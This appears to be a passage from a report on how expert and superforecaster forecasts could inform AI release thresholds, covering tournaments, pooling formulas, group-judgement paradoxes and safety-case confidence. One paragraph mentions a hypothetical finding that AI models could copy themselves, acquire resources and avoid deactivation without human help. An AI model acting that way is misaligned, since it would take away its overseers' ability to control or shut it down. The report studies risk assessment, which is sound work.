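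Lack of interest may be less of a problem for AI thresholds. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. But a company that has promised to stop at 30% needs to know which it is. The questions would still have to be relevant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* criticises the earlier American tournaments for favouring questions that were easy to write and settle over ones more useful to policymakers.

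Samotin and colleagues also asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent of interviewees said yes, but some of the others feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. Such a rule would suit an AI company well. If a panel's median forecast was 12% and the safety team's estimate was 2%, the team would have to write down what it thought the panel had missed.

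### The British platform

Britain started its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). INFER (2023), a forecasting platform supported by the American government, reported that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023. That year, the two platforms began asking their users identical questions about science and technology, including some about AI.

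Cosmic Bazaar differs from the American market in ways that may have helped it last. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that runs it, is responsible for the quality of British intelligence analysis, so running the tournament fits its job. Forecasters state probabilities directly, which is easier than trading. They are anonymous and use only public information. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes how they can also comment, vote for one another's comments and attend seminars on the questions. For the joint project with INFER, the organisers asked for written rationales as well as numbers.

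However, participation is a weak measure of success. Only about 200 people forecast regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. The results are not public, so outsiders can't check how accurate the forecasts are or whether they have changed any decision.

### What American analysts have to write

American analysts must also follow a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which calls for both likelihoods and reasons. According to Samotin and colleagues, the directive requires analysts to address alternative hypotheses and use structured techniques to reduce bias, and it gives guidelines for expressing uncertainty clearly.

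It provides seven phrases for likelihood, each with a fixed probability range. "Almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might write that an attack is very unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informant.

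The directive also requires analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions, explain what makes them uncertain, and say how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's February Risk Report would have had to mention the five people who initially gave a different answer.

The fixed phrases prevent some misunderstandings, but only among people who use the same scale. An American intelligence analyst can call a 15% risk "very unlikely", but the IPCC's climate scientists can't. The directive's phrases and the IPCC's are both too coarse for a company that has promised to stop at a particular percentage. An AI company could adopt the directive's rules about reasons almost unchanged, but it would have to ask its analysts for percentages.

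## How well forecasts about AI have done

Most of the evidence that pooled forecasts are accurate comes from politics and economics, where forecasters can look back at decades of similar events. Few forecasts about AI have been scored, and the results are mixed. Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve at tests, but they also greatly overestimated how much models would help laboratory beginners in one careful trial.

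### A tournament about extinction

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Two of the organisers had already co-written *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which points out that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and have few good short-term indicators.

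The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and written rationales, and FRI offered prizes for good rationales. For distant events, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that persuasion changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants. The superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. A regulator with a limit of 1% would have acted on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'.

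Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the details by the time they came. Others mentioned hastily written notes and participants' loyalty to their own teams. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they would not face embarrassment if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones. This is weak evidence, since anyone who sincerely expects the danger to come from much more powerful systems would forecast the same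 way.

The experts' median might also have been different if FRI had recruited other experts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority.

### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

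| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. Someone who initially had no idea which group understood AI better should have moved to odds of 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1, in favour of the experts after the olympiad result. The fair odds after all four questions are likely to be much closer to that than to the roughly 65 to 1 given by multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying badly overcounts the evidence, because models improving faster than expected probably explains all four results.

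Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were nearly equal in accuracy. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

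Pooling helped a good deal. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, which on a bell curve is the distance from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. It did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the existing trend, however. FRI explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, for which trends persisted, or unlikely events that did not occur. (The forecasting site Metaculus has reported that its own AI forecasts comfortably beat naive baselines, but on a different set of questions.)

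A company that polls a panel about next year's models should plot the trend beside the panel's median forecast. If the panel expects slower progress than the trend implies, someone should explain why.

### What a good score can't settle

One way to choose between 0.38% and 3% would be to rely on the more accurate forecasters. FRI divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

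Suppose a regulator discards the less accurate half of a panel of forecasters. If accuracy is unrelated to how worried the forecasters are, the median will stay about the same. She will have learned nothing about whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters are right.

Forecasting skill may still help with long-run questions. Skilled forecasters may disagree about matters that no question ending in 2025 could test, and 38 questions, few of them about AI, could easily miss a modest relationship. But favoring the lower figure because it comes from superforecasters requires evidence that their skill extends to long-run questions, and the tournament provides none. The experts' better forecasts of AI test results don't justify the higher figure either.

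Track records are still useful for near-term questions like those the forecaster has already answered. If a panel has accurately predicted minor security incidents for eight quarters, a company has good reason to use its forecast for the ninth. The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

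### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10%, while the eleven worried participants, all experts, began at 25%.

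After eight weeks the median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Debate caused little of this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger said that the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery.

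According to FRI, the sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

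That last difference makes it harder to settle such disputes by requiring written reasons, because a longer argument won't resolve a disagreement about how much long arguments should count.

FRI also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One was a finding by METR, then called ARC Evals, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying that 0.9-point rise by the 1% chance gives an expected increase of 0.009 percentage points. By that measure the question looks almost worthless, even though a "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold.

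Before it trains a model, a company could have each side record which test results would change its recommendation. This would take little effort and make it much harder for either side to explain away a result afterwards.

People with very different estimates of a risk may still favour the same decision. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risks. The gap between their estimates would matter much more under a rule that blocks a release when the estimated risk exceeds a fixed percentage.

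### One in fifteen million

FRI also surveyed members of the public about extinction. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages, but when they answered in odds it was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that the examples given with the question, as well as the odds format, could have influenced people's answers, particularly if they included many very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. One commenter suggested repeating the survey with common events written as odds and rare ones as percentages, which would help separate the two effects.

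An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. A tenth of the public's shift on a logarithmic scale would divide an estimate by about 4 (750,000^0.1 ≈ 3.9). This would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 0.8% and remove most of the gap between them and the superforecasters.

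An organiser can check this in her own panel by asking a random half of the members for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two medians fall on opposite sides of the company's limit, the panel's estimates are not precise enough to apply that limit.

### A virology test passed years early

When deciding whether to release a model, a company usually wants to know how much a particular ability would increase a particular risk, and whether safeguards would reduce that risk. The decision rarely depends on the probability of extinction by 2100. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put such questions about risk and safeguards to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters.

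Researchers asked experts for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Another scenario assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median forecast was 1.25% in that case, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. If these figures are right, the safeguards would prevent at least 0.0085 × 100,000, or 850, expected deaths in that year. A regulator can weigh that benefit against the cost of screening, which she can't do with a forecast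 for the end of the century.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The early result undermined the 0.3% as well as the date. Suppose one expert held both median views. If *p* was her probability that AI would match the virologists in time, and *r* was the risk if it didn't, then:

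0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* was at most 20%. Once o3 had matched the virologists, her figures implied a risk of 1.5%, five times her headline estimate of 0.3%. The forecasters had in effect said when to discard the 0.3%, so a company still quoting it a year later would have been using an outdated estimate.

The 1.5% is also a conditional forecast, so it may overstate the effect of the ability itself. An expert who imagines AI passing the test years early may also imagine faster progress in everything else, and her answer would then include the danger from that progress.

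### Beginners in a laboratory

A trial by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025 suggests that forecasters do not consistently underestimate AI, and that a regulator should not adjust their estimates upward by default. Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use several AI models as well as the internet, and Active Site had arranged for some of the models to run without their biosecurity safeguards.

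Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe what 77 forecasters had predicted about the share who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But if the true success rate with AI had been 16%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes in less than one in 200 trials. Even the superforecasters' forecasts were too high, though they were the closest. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

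The two biological results are compatible, because a model can answer virologists' questions better than virologists do while a beginner using it still fails to keep cells alive. Forecasters underestimated performance on the written test and overestimated it on the practical work, so no single correction would have improved both forecasts. Raising every estimate because of the olympiad result, for example, would have made the laboratory forecast worse. The laboratory trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so it gives only indirect evidence about the much stronger models that companies are releasing now.

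Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. Asked about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of how future trial results would change the risk also varied much less than before. Four months of argument about extinction had produced far less agreement. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some of the agreement may be imitation, but a measured result seems to have increased agreement more than rationales did.

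### A monthly panel

Since June 2025, FRI has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with members of the public. In the wave of May and June 2026, reported in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

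| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant under slow progress, but under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The difference is about twelvefold for 2030 and fivefold for the later dates. In their rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed hundreds of millions of people.

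Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on at least one question. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%.

To use the table, a regulator has to know how likely rapid progress is. The first report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, would answer 23% to that question and 0% if asked for the probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, FRI revised the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post.

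Recent evidence favours the faster scenarios. In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that AI completes four times out of five. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the best result by the end of the year as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, and nearly caught up with them.

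Precise wording can also make a forecast miss what a decision-maker cares about. The panel gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but that distinction would hardly have mattered to a company worried about losing customers overnight.

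The panel's forecasts about mathematics have the same problem. In August and September 2025, it estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert medians of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the project, gave 2% for 2027.

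Mayland gave 2% for the end of 2027 but 40% for 2030, so he was not pessimistic about AI. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. An AI-assisted proof published in 2026 would therefore come too late to count. Even if one were published, Mayland's 2% would still earn an excellent score, and so would the 2% of someone who thought AI was incapable of such mathematics.

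## What is lost when many judgements become one number

Anyone who saw only Mayland's 2% would have misjudged his views on AI. Combining a panel's answers into one number discards much more information, and the choice of what to discard can decide whether a company releases a model.

### The formula can decide the case

A company has promised not to release a model if the chance of some serious harm is above 1%. Its five assessors estimate the chance at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 5% and 25%.

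| Formula | Pooled estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.4% | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | Stop |
| Mean | 6.1% | Stop |

A small change in one estimate can reverse the middle result. If the least worried assessor says 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.92% and the company can go ahead. Few people could explain why they chose 0.1% rather than 0.05% for something that has never happened.

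The argument for the mean rests on an analogy with lotteries. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. If you can't tell the urns apart and draw a marble from one, your chance of red is 60%. A regulator who finds five assessors equally credible is like someone choosing among five urns, so by this argument she should act on the mean of their estimates, 6.1%.

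But one person contributed 5 of those 6.1 points. On a panel of five, anyone who answers above 5% pushes the mean over the 1% limit, whatever the others answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, but reply that colleagues who notice this should give the exaggerator less weight. That is hard to do on an anonymous panel.

When a panel reports its median estimate, an assessor who is already above the median cannot raise the result by giving a higher number. But the median amounts to a majority vote, because on a panel of five it is above 1% only if at least three people put the risk above 1%. The median's good record in the political forecasting tournament is little evidence about risks this small.

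The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Suppose two assessors put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1% and 50%. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous. If each assessor updates first, they reach 3.9% and 80%, which average 42%. If the organiser averages first and then updates the 25.5%, she gets 58%. With the geometric mean of odds, she gets 29% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. It is useful to a panel whose evidence keeps changing, but it assumes that everyone agrees on how strong the new evidence is.

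Sometimes all three formulas are wrong, because none of them can give a figure outside the range of the answers. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should go higher than either. If the two facts are independent evidence, the odds are:

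(3/7) × (2/3) × 19 ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%

The 19 is there because both analysts' odds already include the starting odds of 1 to 19, which should count only once. An organiser who has only the two numbers can't know that she should do this calculation unless she asks what each analyst saw.

A company should at least choose its formula before it sees the answers. It can also calculate the result with all three formulas. If the results fall on the same side of the limit, the choice of formula doesn't affect the decision. If they don't, the panel probably contains two camps that disagree about something important.

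### When experts disagree about how the world works

FRI's sceptics began with a median forecast of 0.1% for an AI catastrophe, and its worriers began with 25%. The mean of the two is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8%. Neither result describes what either group thought.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has spent decades collecting experts' judgements on climate and energy, generally advises against combining them. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns that if experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined answer may not represent anyone's judgement. He would show decision-makers the range of judgements instead.

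Morgan, the physicist David Keith and others gave similar advice in a 2009 report for the CCSP, the US government's climate research programme. A pollster samples people to estimate what a population thinks, but someone consulting experts wants to know what is true, and one expert may be right when all the others are wrong. The report therefore recommends working out the implications of each school of thought separately, citing Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) in support.

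Morgan is firmest about calculations in which the output doesn't rise in proportion to the input. Suppose a company's security team can block 600 misuse attempts a day. One expert expects 10 attempts a day and another expects 1,000. The average is 505, so the team appears able to block them all. But if the second expert is right, 400 attempts a day get through. Doing the calculation separately for each expert makes this clear.

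One objection to leaving estimates uncombined is that a regulator must either allow or forbid a release. If her advisers won't combine their estimates, she'll have to do it in her head, knowing less about the subject than they do and leaving no record of the weights she used. Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should combine the estimates for that reason.

They are right if the two schools of thought lead to different decisions, which is worth checking. Suppose the sceptics put the risk of a full release at 0.1% and the risk of a release to vetted customers at 0.05%, while the worriers say 25% and 0.8%. Both groups put the risk of the limited release below 1%, so the company can choose it without deciding who is right. If the organiser had pooled only the estimates for a full release, nobody would have noticed this option.

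### Two accepted premises and a rejected conclusion

A committee that votes can lose the connection between its verdict and its reasons. Imagine a company whose rules allow a release only if the tests would have found any serious danger and the safeguards hold. Three reviewers vote as follows:

| Reviewer | The tests would have found the danger | The safeguards hold | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
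| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| George | Yes | No | No |
| Helen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer is consistent, but the committee accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. The cyber safety case described earlier had six sub-claims. If seven reviewers assess it, six of them might each reject a different sub-claim while the seventh accepts them all. Every sub-claim then passes by six votes to one, even though six of the seven reviewers oppose the release.

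Changing how votes are counted won't solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit proved that no method can always give a complete and consistent set of group judgements while meeting three modest conditions. The method must work for any consistent opinions the members hold, treat all members equally, and settle every claim by the same rule, based only on what members think of that claim.

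Committees usually drop the last condition. Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes two ways to do so. Members can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, or discuss the premises and then vote only on the conclusion.

If Farah, George and Helen vote on the premises, they approve a release that two of them think breaks the rules. If they vote on the conclusion, they block it, but they can't give the company a reason that most of them accept. An engineer who asks what to fix will learn that one majority is satisfied with the tests and a different majority is satisfied with the safeguards.

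The two procedures also make different mistakes. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of judging each premise correctly, and all these judgements are independent, the committee approves the release this often:

| Situation | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 80% | 70% |
| One premise is false | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the premises lets through more of the models that should pass and more of those that shouldn't. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, voting on the conclusion is better whenever more than about 4% of models have one false premise.

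Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) compared several procedures and found that voting on the premises was best when a group wants to judge both the reasons and the conclusion correctly, though they add that this isn't always easy to do. Getting the reasons right matters a lot to a regulator who will reuse them for the next model. For a single release that could be catastrophic, the extra caution of voting on the conclusion is probably worth more.

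The dilemma remains when reviewers give probabilities instead of votes. Suppose each reviewer gives a premise 90% if they voted yes and 20% if they voted no, and treats the two premises as independent. The median for each premise is 90%, which implies an 81% chance that both are true. But Farah's probability that both are true is 81%, while George's and Helen's are each 18%, so the median for the conclusion is 18%. Using means makes the gap much smaller, with 44% calculated from the premises and 39% from the reviewers' conclusions.

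A committee can hold both votes. If the results conflict, George should explain to the others why he thinks the safeguards will fail, and Helen should explain what she thinks the tests missed. If neither persuades anyone, the committee can block the release and list both doubts, which gives the company two things to work on.

### Reporting ignorance separately

People who give the same probability can differ greatly in how much they know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts show this difference by also reporting Belief and Plausibility, two quantities from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.

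In Lohn's example, a die has one face with a star, two blank faces, and three faces nobody has seen. Belief counts only the evidence for a star, so it is 1/6. Plausibility subtracts the evidence against a star from 1, and two faces are blank, so it is 4/6. Someone who judges only by the three visible faces would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% of her confidence into three parts: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Then:

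Belief = *C*, Plausibility = 1 − *N*, probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Two experts could both give a probability of 25% with very different triplets:

| *C*, *N*, *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

One expert thinks she has all the relevant evidence, and most of it points away from catastrophe. Another has almost no evidence in either direction.

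However, the two experts share a probability only because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. The second expert has no obvious reason to extend the 1-to-3 ratio in her tiny amount of evidence to everything she doesn't know. If she split her ignorance evenly, her probability would be 49.9%, and the chance of a star would be 5/12. Perhaps the experts should have given different probabilities.

Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. Policymakers would go on asking for probabilities, but would add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers could show where a disagreement lies. FRI's sceptics and worriers could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only over how strong the case against it was. (Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest otherwise.)

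Plausibility also fits OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard. A company that has barely tested a model would have to report a Plausibility near 1, and could lower it only by finding evidence of safety. But a strict limit on Plausibility would stop nearly every new kind of model, including harmless ones.

Combining these numbers is harder than combining probabilities. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 0.042 and another gives 0.03. The second rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule is a serious weakness, and that Belief and Plausibility are as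 hard to verify as probabilities.

### Why one probability may be enough, and when it isn't

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a decision-maker who has to act today needs only one probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that ranges of 50% to 70% and 20% to 100% should lead to the same choice if all values within each range are equally credible, because both have a midpoint of 60%.

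Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that if they will pay extra for the known urn whichever colour wins, they are acting as though red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that caution should affect how someone values each outcome. A regulator who fears a catastrophe should treat it as very bad without changing its estimated probability.

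This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ignorance justifies refusing to give a number, but it doesn't settle whether to act now or look for more evidence first.

Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and a regulator pauses any model above 1%. Model A's risk depends entirely on whether it can carry out one step of an attack, which a two-week test would settle. Everybody agrees on what model B can do, and its 2% is the chance that a capable criminal group tries to use it to cause serious harm. The regulator should pause both today. But testing A has a 98% chance of showing that it is safe to release, while no test of B would change its risk estimate.

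Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report an estimate's *responsiveness*, which is how much it might change by a given date and why. This is more useful for timing a decision than Lohn's measure of ignorance, because people can know very little about something and have no way to learn more. For example, nobody knows how criminals will use next year's models, and another month of tests may not help much.

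The CCSP report is warier and advises against most attempts to put a probability on a probability, since they encourage people to imagine a "true" probability that the expert is trying to guess. It makes an exception for cases where two experts both say 30% but one knows the science well and the other hardly knows it. The first expert's estimate should move less when new evidence arrives, and that difference is worth reporting.

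### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. In the account that Friedman and Zeckhauser use, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there as high as 95%. Most of those present seemed to put it at about 80%, Michael Morell of the CIA said 60%, and some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion".

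Friedman and Zeckhauser treat estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% as equally credible and get a mean of 69%. The median is 70% and the geometric mean of odds is 75%, so the choice of formula made little difference here, though it can matter a lot for small risks.

They write that Obama instead settled on about 50%, and suspect that he gave the lowest estimates too much weight. WUSF (2014) quotes a television interview from the week after the raid in which he called it "a 55-45 situation". *The Point Of Probabilities* argues that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and wasn't estimating a probability.

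The mean of 69% doesn't show that some estimates were more credible than others, or why. The lowest, 40%, came from a "Red Team" told to question the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. Dropping it raises the mean to 78%. The team leader knew the intelligence well but may have become too attached to the theory, or may have exaggerated to encourage a raid. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, which had made him cautious about drawing conclusions from partial evidence.

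Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the analysts should have weighed one another's credibility, perhaps with a colleague acting as "synthesizer", and then given Obama one probability and one statement of responsiveness. In one of their examples, the estimate is 70% and a month's further work would leave it between 60% and 80%. In another, the estimate is also 70%, but a month's work would have a 35% chance of confirming that bin Laden is there and a 15% chance of ruling it out. Waiting is far more valuable in the second case, though every extra week gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance and leave.

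This would have spared Obama a job he was badly placed to do. But the synthesizer's choice of weights could change the answer by nine percentage points or more, so he would still have needed to hear the reasons for those weights. Whether that difference mattered depends on how sure he needed to be. If he was willing to order the raid at any probability above 45%, every pooled figure was high enough.

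Bin Laden was in the compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser caution that a good outcome doesn't show that the process was sound. We also can't learn much from the outcome about who had judged the evidence best, because it favours the team leader's 95% estimate over the Red Team's 40% by odds of only about 2.4 to 1.

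## How well written safety arguments hold up

Obama would have wanted the synthesizer's reasons, but those reasons might have been bad. A forecaster gets a score once the outcome is known. Nobody scores written safety arguments this way, and a system can run for years without an accident even if the argument for its safety is bad. People can still work out how much confidence an argument deserves, and study arguments that failed.

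### Seven parts that must all hold

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine a small part of the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. It covers new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The developer claims that if criminals use its model for such an attack, it will take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

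Each of the three steps needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is good enough. The developer also needs a reason to think that the three steps together are sufficient. The argument therefore has seven parts, and it fails if any one of them fails.

If the parts are independent, a reader can multiply her confidence in each. Suppose she wants to be 95% sure of the whole and is equally sure, *p*, of every part:

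*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

A more cautious method is to add up the doubts. Her doubt about each part is 1 − *p*, and her doubt about the whole can't be more than seven times that:

7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

Either way, she has to be about 99.3% sure of each part. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second works without it. If doubts overlap, the total is only smaller.)

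Hardly anyone could honestly be 99.3% sure that a company will detect every new kind of attack within a day. As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three steps, with some doubt about the other parts. Multiplying the confidence levels gave about 20% confidence in the whole argument, and adding up the doubts left none. The full safety case has many more parts than this.

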